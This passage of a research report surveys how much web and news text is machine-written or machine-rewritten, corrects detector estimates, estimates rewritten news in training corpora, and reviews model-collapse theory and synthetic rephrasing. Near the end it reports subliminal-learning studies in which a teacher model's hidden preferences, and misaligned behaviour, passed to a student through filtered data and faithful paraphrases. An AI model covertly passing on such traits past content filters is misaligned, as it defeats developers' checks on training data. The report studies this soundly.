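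If both rates held across the whole collection, human-written articles with an error would still outnumber fully AI-generated articles with a hallucination. They would make up about 4.5 percent of everything published (5 percent of 90.9 percent), compared with about 2.1 percent (41 percent of 5.2 percent).

Quotations suggest that many of the flagged articles contain genuine reporting. Among flagged articles with at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76 percent included a long quotation that Pangram judged to be human. A model apparently wrote the text around words that a person had said or written. Both a rewriting pipeline and a reporter using a chatbot would produce articles like this, so the quotations don't show which one was responsible.

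### Copies and near-copies

The newspaper survey's short analysis of duplicates is the closest it comes to measuring rewriting. The researchers gave each pair of articles a similarity score, with identical texts scoring 1. They called pairs scoring at least 0.95 exact duplicates and pairs scoring from 0.85 to just under 0.95 semantically similar. The Associated Press was the most common source. Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of the exact duplicates and 14.3 percent of the similar ones as AI-generated.

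Rewriting would cause an effect in this direction. A newspaper that prints agency copy unchanged keeps the agency's human wording. If a model rewords the copy, the article is similar but no longer identical to other newspapers' versions, and Pangram is likely to flag it as AI-generated.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many such articles there were. Pangram flagged 6.7 percent of the 16,580 duplicates overall, with a rate of 14.3 percent in the similar group and 3.1 percent in the rest. For those rates to be consistent, about a third of the duplicates (some 5,300 articles) must have been in the similar group. Pangram would have flagged about 760 of those, or 0.4 percent of all the articles in the survey.

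Even this small number includes articles that aren't rewrites. The byline "Advance Local Weather Alerts" appears on 404 of the duplicates, and weather alerts resemble one another because they follow a template. If Pangram flagged 81 percent of them, as it did Advance's weather articles in general, they would account for around 330 of the 1,100 flagged duplicates. But the analysis could find a rewrite only if its source was also in the sample and the wording or content had stayed close enough to score 0.85. It would not have counted a rewrite of a story from a television station's website, such as Nota's day care article. The 0.4 percent is therefore a rough indication that machine rewriting happens inside ordinary newspapers, and could be too high or too low.

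### Common Crawl

Newspapers are a small part of the web. The largest survey of the rest is by Visokay and colleagues. Their tests of open Pangram and Binoculars on older pages were a by-product of this survey. They sampled 5,118,347 pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They drew extra pages from the most heavily linked sites, which a simple random sample would mostly miss, and then weighted the results to match the makeup of each crawl.

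An estimated 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited (95 percent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Most linked sites | 11.6% |
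| Least linked sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The researchers ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when more sites, and more important ones, link to it. The top group contains about 900 domains, including the Internet Archive, the European Union and the *Financial Times*. National news outlets are mostly in the groups just below. The lowest group contains nine-tenths of all domains and about two-fifths of the pages. The two lowest groups accounted for 79 percent of the increase in AI text since December 2021. The pattern remained when the researchers gave every group the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types, so differences in these don't explain it.

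New rewriting sites are probably near the bottom of this ranking, since few other sites have had reason to link to them. Bought titles such as *Space Daily* are an exception because they keep the links they earned under earlier owners. But the least linked group also includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. The survey does not distinguish reworded news stories from chatbot-written sales pages.

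The share of AI text in a training corpus built from Common Crawl may not be 24 percent. Many corpora combine snapshots from several years, and the older ones contain little AI text. The growth rates above imply an average of only about 6 percent over the whole period, with each year weighted equally. Filtering and deduplication also change the share, but the survey did not measure whether they raise or lower it.

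### All pages or new pages

Other surveys of the web have produced shares from 10 to 35 percent. Much of the spread comes from what they counted.

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through the AI-text detector open Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, it flagged 10 percent of all pages, but more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The overall share is lower because a crawl also collects older pages, and those that haven't been edited since ChatGPT's release can't contain its writing.

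Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted only new material. They drew monthly samples of web pages from the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies. They used the oldest copy of each page and took its longest paragraph if that was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector Pangram 3 classified about 35 percent of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

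Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search-engine optimisation, studied new English-language articles. According to Visokay and colleagues, it found that the share generated by AI rose steeply at first, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

| Survey | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, every language | August 2026 | About 24%, corrected for detector error |
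| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

The two 35 percent figures are less comparable than they seem. Only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center methodology, and those pages are not a random sample. News articles and blog posts tend to have dates, while shops' product pages usually don't. The Pew figure also covers pages from more than three and a half years, while the Internet Archive figure covers a few months.

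A stable share of AI text in new articles can coexist with a rising share on the web as a whole.

In a hypothetical crawl, new pages replace 30 percent of the pages each year, and 35 percent of the new pages contain AI text. If 10 percent of all pages contain AI text at the start, the share will be 17.5 percent after one year and about 23 percent after two.

The total keeps rising because new pages replace older ones that contain less AI text, but each year's rise is smaller than the last, and the share never exceeds 35 percent. If Graphite's plateau is real and applies to other kinds of page, the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured should soon slow.

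### Correcting for detector errors

Visokay and colleagues are alone among these surveys in correcting their main estimate for detector error. For the others, the formula from the detector tests turns a flagged share *F* into an estimate of the true share *π*, given the detector's sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*:

$$\pi=\frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

Both errors matter, and they pull in opposite directions. The newspaper survey has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent from its check on older opinion pieces, but no sensitivity measured on published news. *Synthetic Sources?* supplies a pessimistic one. Its researchers took 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and Pangram missed 33 of them, or 31.4 percent. If all 105 really were machine-written, its sensitivity was 68.6 percent, and the true share in newspapers would be

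$$\pi=\frac{0.091-0.001}{0.686-0.001}\approx0.13$$

or 13 percent. If Pangram missed nothing, the share would be about 9 percent. Some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, and the two studies probably used different versions of Pangram, so the answer lies somewhere between 9 and 13 percent.

Open Pangram flagged 10 percent of the English pages in the Pew survey. Its false positive rate was about 1 percent on pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues measured its sensitivity at 72 percent on an English benchmark. With these rates, the same calculation raises the estimate to 12.7 percent.

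This is still far below the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. The two surveys used the same archive and detector, one month apart, and both counted pages of all ages. Both estimates can be right only if open Pangram detected just 28 percent or so of the AI text in the Pew sample.

Two differences in method could make the Pew survey less sensitive to AI text than the study by Visokay and colleagues. The Pew researchers used text files prepared by Common Crawl, which usually include menus and footers, and this human-written boilerplate could lower an AI article's score. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages with little of it. Their cut-off was also probably more lenient, since it flagged 4.5 percent of early English-only pages, while Pew's flagged about 1 percent of early pages. A more lenient cut-off would catch more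 AI text but also flag more human text.

All this probably adds up to a factor of no more than two. The Pew researchers also ran 62,370 of their pages through a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, and got similar totals. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of pages, but most pages were easy cases with no sign of AI. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. These figures imply that each detector flagged about 5 percent of the pages, and that each flagged only about two-thirds of the pages the other did.

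The higher estimate also has weaknesses. The researchers combined two detectors so that each could compensate for the other's mistakes, but in the fitted model Binoculars flagged machine-written pages barely more often than human ones (*s* − *f* was close to zero), so the English figure depends almost entirely on open Pangram. The corrected share for 2019 should have been zero but ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percent, depending on how well linked the sites were, so one or two percentage points of the 24 percent may be leftover false positives. Another error lowers the estimate, because the detectors tend to miss the same texts and the model treats a page that both miss as stronger evidence of human writing than it is.

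The estimate for pages with no English is the least reliable. It relies on open Pangram's sensitivity of 36 percent on the multilingual benchmark, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered. At that sensitivity, an estimate of 17.0 percent means that open Pangram flagged about 6 percent of these pages. If its sensitivity on these pages were 71 percent, as Pangram 4's was on the same benchmark, the true share would be about 9 percent. The published interval of 15.4 to 18.4 percent doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

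The two surveys' estimates of AI text on English pages range from roughly 13 to 33 percent. In both, AI text increases through 2026 and is far more common on .com sites than on .edu and .gov sites.

### Variety, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about how AI text changes the web's text. For each one, they measured a property of each monthly sample and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's share of AI text.

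| Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Share of factual claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links to other pages per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Repetitiveness, measured by file compression | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Similarity in writing style | 0.24 | 0.17 |

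Only the first two results are statistically significant, and they remain so after a correction for testing six hypotheses. Correlations between monthly series are weak evidence on their own, since anything that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with AI text. The comparison between individual pages is more convincing. AI pages had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, which is 33 percent higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both numbers are close to zero on a scale where 1 means identical, so two random AI pages still have little in common.

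The average score for positive tone was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the others, or 107 percent higher for AI pages. This doesn't prove that models make the text they are given more positive. AI text is most common on .com sites, many of which sell something, and sales copy is positive whether a person or a model writes it. The program that scored the tone was also trained on tweets and read only the first 500 characters of each page. The browser experiment by Xia and colleagues is better evidence about news because it compared each summary with its source. In that experiment, summaries of political news lost some of the anger in the original articles.

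The share of refuted claims did not rise with the share of AI text and, if anything, fell slightly. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as a date or a statistic. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. In the researchers' survey of American adults, three-quarters believed that AI content was exposing them to more false information.

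This test was probably too small to detect a modest increase in errors, though it does rule out a collapse in accuracy. Each of the fifty checkers assessed claims from five articles, so together they covered at most 250 articles. Spread over 33 months, that is fewer than eight a month, so one carelessly written article could change a month's result.

Researchers in the newspaper survey compared AI articles directly with human ones, read each article for any error, and found the AI articles eight times as likely to contain a hallucination. The web study instead compared one month with another, and its checkers saw only the claims that a model had picked out. Neither method would detect most meaning drift. If a rewrite drops "allegedly" or the name of a source, a checker may well find the remaining claim supported, often by other copies of the same story.

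### Sources cited by AI search engines

Machine-written pages can also reach people through AI search engines, which look up web pages and combine them into an answer. *Synthetic Sources?* examined the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The study collected 26,266 pages and extracted text from 19,154. Pangram classified about 16 percent of those as AI-generated.

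| Search engine | Cited sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

If sensitivity were 68.6 percent, the pessimistic estimate from the researchers' own test, and there were no false positives, the overall share would be 23 percent instead of 16. The researchers reported the lower figure and left out pages that Pangram labelled only "possibly AI".

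Copilot's rate was nearly four times ChatGPT's on the same questions. AI-generated sources were spread over many sites. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia and including many government sites, received 24 percent of all citations but only 3 percent of those to AI-generated pages. Common Crawl has a similar pattern, with AI text most common on obscure sites. Few news outlets were among the 25, and the audit did not record how many of the AI pages were rewritten news.

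### How much rewritten news a training corpus might contain

None of these surveys gives the share of rewritten news in a training corpus, but they supply some of the numbers for a rough calculation. The first is how much news a corpus contains. For *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues trained small language models on a mixture of 59.85 billion tokens (words and word fragments), 8.8 percent of which came from CC-News. The experiment did not study rewriting, and other developers use different proportions.

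The second number, *a*, is the machine-written share of that news, and the third, *r*, is the share of the machine-written news that rewords someone else's report. If news makes up a share *c* of the corpus, then machine-rewritten news makes up *c* × *a* × *r* of it.

> *This example is hypothetical.* The corpus has the same share of CC-News as the experimental mixture. The low case uses the share of newspaper articles that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated, the middle case adds those it labelled mixed, and the high case assumes that news sites are like the least linked sites in Common Crawl. The values of *r* are guesses.

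| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in the corpus (*c*) | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Machine-written share of the news (*a*) | 5.2% | 9.1% | 27.5% |
| Rewritten share of that (*r*) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Rewritten news in the corpus | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

In the middle case, a mixture of that size would contain about 240 million tokens of rewritten news, or around 300,000 articles of the average length in the newspaper survey. The high case is more than 15 times the low one, and most of the uncertainty comes from *a* and *r*.

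The age of the news matters at least as much. If most of the CC-News articles in a mixture date from before 2023, the rewritten share will be close to zero. The calculation also leaves out news in the general web portion of the corpus, which made up 40 percent of the tokens in the experimental mixture and came from Common Crawl pages of every kind. Deduplication would raise the rewritten share somewhat, because it deletes reprints and keeps rewrites.

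To estimate *r*, researchers would need to take a random sample of recent CC-News articles and search inside and outside the archive for the source of each article that a detector flags, perhaps using the entity-novelty test. Better detectors alone would not be enough, because a detector gives the same result for a reworded agency story as for an invented one.

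## Theory and experiments on training with machine-written text

The survey figures roughly suggest that machine-rewritten news makes up between 0.1 and 1.8 percent of a training corpus. How much damage this does depends on what a language model learns from text that other models wrote. Research findings on this seem to conflict. Theorists have shown that models can get steadily worse when they learn from the output of earlier models, but developers spend large amounts of computing time having models reword web pages, because training on the reworded text raises models' test scores.

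### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse in 2023, and their 2024 article in *Nature* is the usual reference for it. They trained a model on real data, then trained each later model only on data generated by the one before it.

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, describes the resulting decline in stages. Early on, models lose rare patterns while their average performance still looks fine. Later their output becomes narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases it stops making sense. Models lose rare patterns first because a sample often misses them. A phrase that occurs on average once in a million words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a million-word sample, and a model trained only on a sample without the phrase can't learn it.

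Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. Training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably mix older human text with newer machine text.

The researchers trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose over the generations, and by the eighth a model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the new stories to the old, the error stayed level or fell. Making the purely synthetic dataset just as large slowed the rise in error but didn't prevent it, so the benefit of keeping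 the old stories didn't come only from having more data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was machine-written, and the results provide little evidence of how well the variety of human writing survives. The results were less reassuring in a similar experiment with pictures of faces, where adding data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost minor features such as glasses.

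### Replacing data and adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their result for linear regression, but the same thing happens when the model is just an estimate of an average. Suppose human data has an unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The first-generation model averages *n* human data points and gets $m_1=\mu+e_1$, where the error $e_1$ has variance σ²/*n*. It then generates *n* new points scattered around $m_1$ instead of μ.

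Under replacement, the second generation averages only the new points. Its estimate is $m_1$ plus a fresh error $e_2$, and the errors keep piling up:

$$m_t=\mu+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(m_t)=\frac{t\sigma^2}{n}$$

Under accumulation, generation *t* averages everything so far. The pool contains $(t-1)n$ old points with average $m_{t-1}$ and *n* new ones with average $m_{t-1}+e_t$. The new error therefore affects only one part in *t* of the data:

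$$m_t=m_{t-1}+\frac{e_t}{t},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(m_t)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many generations follow. The table gives the error variance for *n* = 1,000 and σ = 1.

| What the model learns from | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Generation 1: 1,000 human points | 0.0010 |
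| Generation 10, replacement: 1,000 points from generation 9 | 0.0100 |
| Generation 10, larger replacement: 10,000 points from generation 9 | 0.0029 |
| Generation 10, accumulation: 1,000 human points and 9,000 synthetic ones | 0.0015 |
| For comparison: 10,000 human points | 0.0001 |

In the third row, each generation's synthetic dataset grows in step with the accumulated one. The error still rises without limit, but only as fast as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... Ott's proofs address the same question more rigorously and show that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or stays in the training pool.

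Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the limit holds for a large family of standard statistical methods, not just averages, provided the datasets are large. It holds even though the human share of the data shrinks to 1/*G* by generation *G*. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) also finds that accumulation avoids collapse under standard assumptions, but gives examples outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Language models don't obviously satisfy either paper's assumptions, so for them the experiments matter more than the theorems.

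### Errors that all point the same way

The calculation also assumes that each generation's error is random, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But meaning drift often goes in one direction. For example, when Claude and Gemini models rewrote scientific findings as news, they mostly stated the findings more firmly.

Suppose the average in question is how firmly news articles state their claims, and that every model writes claims firmer by an amount *b* than the text it learned from. Under replacement, the shift after ten generations is 9*b*. Under accumulation it is

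$$b\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10}\right)\approx1.9\,b$$

This is much smaller, but unlike the random error it has no upper limit, and a larger dataset does nothing to reduce it.

Fresh human text does stop the growth. If machine text makes up a share *p* of each new batch of data and people write the rest, the shift settles at

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,b$$

With *p* at 0.35, roughly the AI share of new English pages in two of the web surveys, that is 0.54*b*, or about half the effect of a single rewrite. *Model non-collapse* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for random errors in a different estimation problem. There, collapse does not occur as long as each batch has some chance of including real samples.

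Drift in rewritten news should compound even less than this. In the collapse experiments, models generate text largely from what they have learned, so later models can't recover what earlier ones forgot. A news rewriter starts from an article, usually one that a person reported, and new articles keep adding new names and events. If every rewrite starts from a human report and the rewriting models don't change, the shift in the corpus is only *p* × *b*. A slow loss of hedges and attributions therefore describes the effect of rewritten news better than the usual picture of models forgetting the world.

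### How small a share does harm

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a gloomier result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finding that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, which would include text with systematic drift. They split a model's error into bias, variance and a third term, which causes the collapse when the training data is mixed. Collapse was generally worse for larger models when the two kinds of data differed considerably.

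The average again shows how this can happen. If a fixed share *p* of *N* data points is off by *b*, the expected squared error is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+p^2b^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. When *p* is 1 percent and *b* is a tenth of the standard deviation, the two terms are equal at a million data points. Beyond that, adding more data of the same mixture soon stops helping.

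In *Position*, an argument about how model collapse affects poorly represented communities, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) summarise this research as showing that around 1 percent of synthetic data is enough to break the usual relationship between more data and better performance. In their theoretical example, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10 percent is synthetic. The 1 percent and hundredfold figures both depend on how far the synthetic data is from the real data.

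Rewritten news could plausibly make up 1 percent of the training data. In the example with a million data points, that share makes the estimate wrong by a thousandth of a standard deviation. This error keeps a developer from getting a perfect estimate, but a reader who asks the model about the news would not notice it.

### One result, two verdicts

Part of the disagreement is over the term "model collapse". According to Jarvis and colleagues, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers use it for several distinct effects, and that runaway error is often an artefact of experiments that unrealistically replace earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier counted at least four meanings: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to a few kinds, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of quirks from earlier models.

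Whether the accumulated average in the table has collapsed depends on the definition. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' standard it hasn't, because its error of 0.0015 stays below a fixed limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) instead defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Ten thousand human points would give an error of 0.0001, so the accumulated estimate, whose error is about 15 times larger, has collapsed by this definition.

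Meaning drift is closest to the amplification of quirks. A model could improve on every test its developer runs while learning to write "researchers have discovered" where a journalist would have written "a small study suggests".

### Results from 2026

Wu and colleagues studied many models that learn from one another, which is closer to the real web than a single model trained on its own output. They draw an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output, and treat human data as a source with no incoming arrows. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from models with no path back to a reliable source, even if it also learns from a good source. Their proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods.

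Stories from a content farm that rewrites newspapers originate in human reporting, however many times they have been rewritten. Stories from sites that invent their news do not, and neither would those from two farms that rewrote only each other's stories. However, nearly every developer's corpus also contains plenty of human text.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, found that the sampling temperature can decide whether accumulation works. To sample at temperature *T*, a model replaces each word's probability $p_i$ with

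$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely words likelier and unlikely words rarer.

> *This example is hypothetical.* At a certain point in crime stories, a model gives "allegedly" a probability of 30 percent and an unhedged wording 70 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, it writes "allegedly" 23 percent of the time. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output and samples in the same way, the share falls below 1 percent after five generations.

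Benati and colleagues trained a small language model on three novels, two by Agatha Christie and one by Anthony Trollope, and then repeatedly added its own output to the training data. At a temperature of 1, the error on other books rose by about 0.0001 per generation. At 0.7 it rose by 0.0087, about 90 times as fast.

A later paper says that earlier language experiments with accumulation used only a temperature of 1, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested 0.3 and found no collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test deserves more weight than the later paper's because it used larger models and far more text. Both tests used models much smaller than commercial ones, so the effect of temperature at commercial scale is unknown.

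### Rewording web pages on purpose

While theorists debated collapse, developers began deliberately adding machine-written text to their corpora through synthetic rephrasing. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) describes using a model to turn web pages into question-and-answer pairs or Wikipedia-style text. According to *MAGA* (Hao, Shen and Li, 2025), this works well on noisy web text, but later work suggests that its benefits may be limited when the source is already good.

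Hao and colleagues at ByteDance tried to get more training text from good sources by rewriting them in different styles. For each page, a small model proposed five combinations of genre and audience, such as a first-aid guide for office workers, and then rewrote the page for each one. This turned 195 billion tokens of educational web text into 770 billion.

They trained models of three sizes with and without the rewrites, keeping the total amount of training the same. In the mixture with rewrites, about 65 percent of the tokens came from rewritten pages and 16 percent from originals. Adding the rewrites raised the average score on a set of standard tests by 0.26 points for the smallest model, 0.95 for the middle one and 2.15 for the largest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The largest model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 5 to 20 percent.

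These models also had a higher error when predicting most kinds of human-written text. A researcher who defines collapse by that error could say it had begun, even though the models did better on nearly everything their developers cared about. Hao and colleagues suggest the models had learned to rely more on context and less on memorising exact sequences of words. Real damage could also raise the error, so the error alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

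Varied wording probably helps because a model trained on a fact in only one setting may fail to recall it in another. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found this in *Facts in Stats*, using tiny models and artificial facts.

### Yandex's long training runs

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report by the Russian company Yandex on a model with 80 billion parameters, gives the most detailed account of rewording at full scale. The developers took encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a set of test questions and gave a model extra training on them in different forms. They compared the results with training on repeated copies of the original pages, which gave a score of 59.5 percent.

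| Extra training text | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | +0.1 |
| Rewrites only | +2.3 |
| Originals and questions | +3.2 |
| Originals and rewrites | +4.6 |
| Originals, questions and rewrites | +6.9 |

The rewrites departed freely from their sources. In one, two sentences about Peter the Great founding Saint Petersburg became a riverboat tour guide's speech. A newspaper would have to retract the invented setting, but in training data it puts the date of the city's founding in another context.

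In a short experiment, adding reworded text raised the score on a harder factual test by about 6 points. But when the developers put the factual pages and their rewrites into a much larger corpus and trained for longer, the expected gains did not appear, and some long runs scored lower than the short ones. They concluded that each useful fact had become rarer relative to the rest of the mixture. Going through the data more times did not help.

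They responded by extending rewording from their most useful sources, mainly encyclopedias, to about 30 percent of their factual web pages. This added about 3 points in a short run. A longer run with all the changes to the corpus gained about 5 points, but those changes included better selection of pages, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from rewording. The explanation about rarity is an inference from the pattern of results, since the report describes no experiment that varied frequency alone.

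If it is right, dilution weakens the effect of bad text on a model as well as the effect of good text. A mistake on a single rewritten page should rarely affect a model trained on trillions of tokens, but a mistaken claim that fifty sites repeat might.

### What separates useful rewording from farm output

Developers and content farms use rewording software that does nearly the same thing, and the farms may even use the better model. The developers' experiments suggest which differences between the two groups' methods matter.

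Developers who rewrite text for training choose sources to improve the model. Yandex found that more than 60 percent of the web pages that would have helped with its test questions were missing from its corpus, either because the crawl never collected them or because a filter removed them. Its developers then built a series of classifiers to find such pages. Content farms instead pick stories that might attract clicks, and they often rewrite agency copy. Rewording this copy can add variety but removes little noise, because the copy is already clear and well organised.

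The prompt also matters, though perfect faithfulness was not the best setting. Hao and colleagues had a judge model score rewrites from 1 to 5 and compared three versions of their rewriting model.

| Version | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 1 or 2 | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 78% | 5% | Improved, then fell behind in longer training |
| Standard | 71% | 7% | Improved throughout |
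| Relaxed | 14% | 60% | Performance collapsed |

The strict version probably fell behind because its rewrites varied less, so training on them became more like repeating the same text. The relaxed version only had to stay roughly on topic, and its results show that careless rewriting can do real damage when there is enough of it.

A rewrite can score well with this judge and still have drifted in meaning, because the judge's instructions allowed it to omit information and add points that were missing from the original. The tests of the trained models covered general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, so they would not reveal whether a model had learned to drop "allegedly". Researchers studying rephrasing have therefore shown that models can gain knowledge from drifted text, but they have hardly tested whether models also learn to change meaning in the same way.

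Developers also check and clean the results. Hao and colleagues deleted stock phrases such as "Please note that" and threw out rewrites that shared very few keywords with their source. Yandex checked the citations in its legal texts and removed references to laws no longer in force. Either company's cleaning would probably have caught some of the leaked instructions on the CopyCop sites, whose text nobody seems to have checked.

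Yandex also found that a fixed template can teach a model bad habits. Its synthetic answers to questions about people's ages always included their dates of birth and, if they had died, of death. In one test, the developers showed the model an example that mentioned Pushkin's year of birth, then asked for the age of a dead writer. The model gave the writer's year of birth. After the developers reworded the training answers in many styles, the problem disappeared from the cases they tested. Rewriting pipelines typically use a single prompt for thousands of articles, so any habit the prompt produces, such as DCWeekly's closing summary, recurs in all of them.

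The last difference is whether the originals are available. In Yandex's test, training on rewrites together with the originals gained twice as much as training on rewrites alone. Hao and colleagues also found that the gap between their good and bad rewrites widened when they left the originals out of the mixture. Developers who reword pages themselves have the originals and can decide the proportions, but a web crawl may contain only the farm's version, unlabeled.

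### Traits that pass through a paraphrase

Even a perfectly faithful rewrite might carry traits of the model that wrote it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. After training on the numbers, a second model, the student, chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

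In the experiment closest to news rewriting, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*) tested whether this also happens through paraphrases. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher was told to love a certain animal, then paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. Another model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a filter removed words associated with the animal.

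The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The control student trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal.

| Teacher's favourite | Extra preference in the student (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | < 0.001 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | < 0.001 |
| Owl | +3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | +2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | +2.1 | 0.026 |

Only the first two effects are large, and the result for wolves would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five animals tested. For dolphins and eagles, though, the effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A teacher that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased claims such as that dolphins are vicious bullies, and its student's preference for dolphins ended up 18.1 points higher than the control's. A second judge found softened insults in fewer than 0.5 percent of the paraphrases.

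The trait must therefore be carried by the choice of words and phrases, in ways the researchers couldn't see. No person rated the paraphrases for faithfulness, so they may still differ subtly in meaning from the originals. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar transfer with Llama 3.1 8B, in which a preference for tigers passed through paraphrases of ordinary instructions. It traces the effect to a single steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour.

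Most of this evidence comes from teacher and student models that share a base model, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes as a condition of Cloud and colleagues' original finding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer can also occur between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of topics. However, Gisler and colleagues point out that in that setting some hints of the trait remained after filtering, so the student may have learned it from the text's content.

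A web crawl is a much weaker channel for passing on a model's traits than the training data in these experiments. The student models trained on their paraphrases for ten epochs, and nearly all of the text came from one teacher model with one strong preference. Rewritten news comes from many models and prompts, and it makes up a small part of a corpus that is usually used to train a new model from scratch. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on paraphrases written by a version of the same model.

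When a CopyCop article openly praises Putin, a model trained on it can learn the slant from the text itself, without subliminal learning. Subliminal learning would matter more when the prompt had a slant that the article didn't express, as when CopyCop's model wrote about Ghislaine Maxwell without mentioning Macron. Nobody has tested whether political slant can spread this way.

### Removing machine text with detectors

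Checking what a text says can't catch a trait passed on through its wording. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model directly. Web pages rarely say which model wrote them, so developers would have to rely on AI-text detectors.

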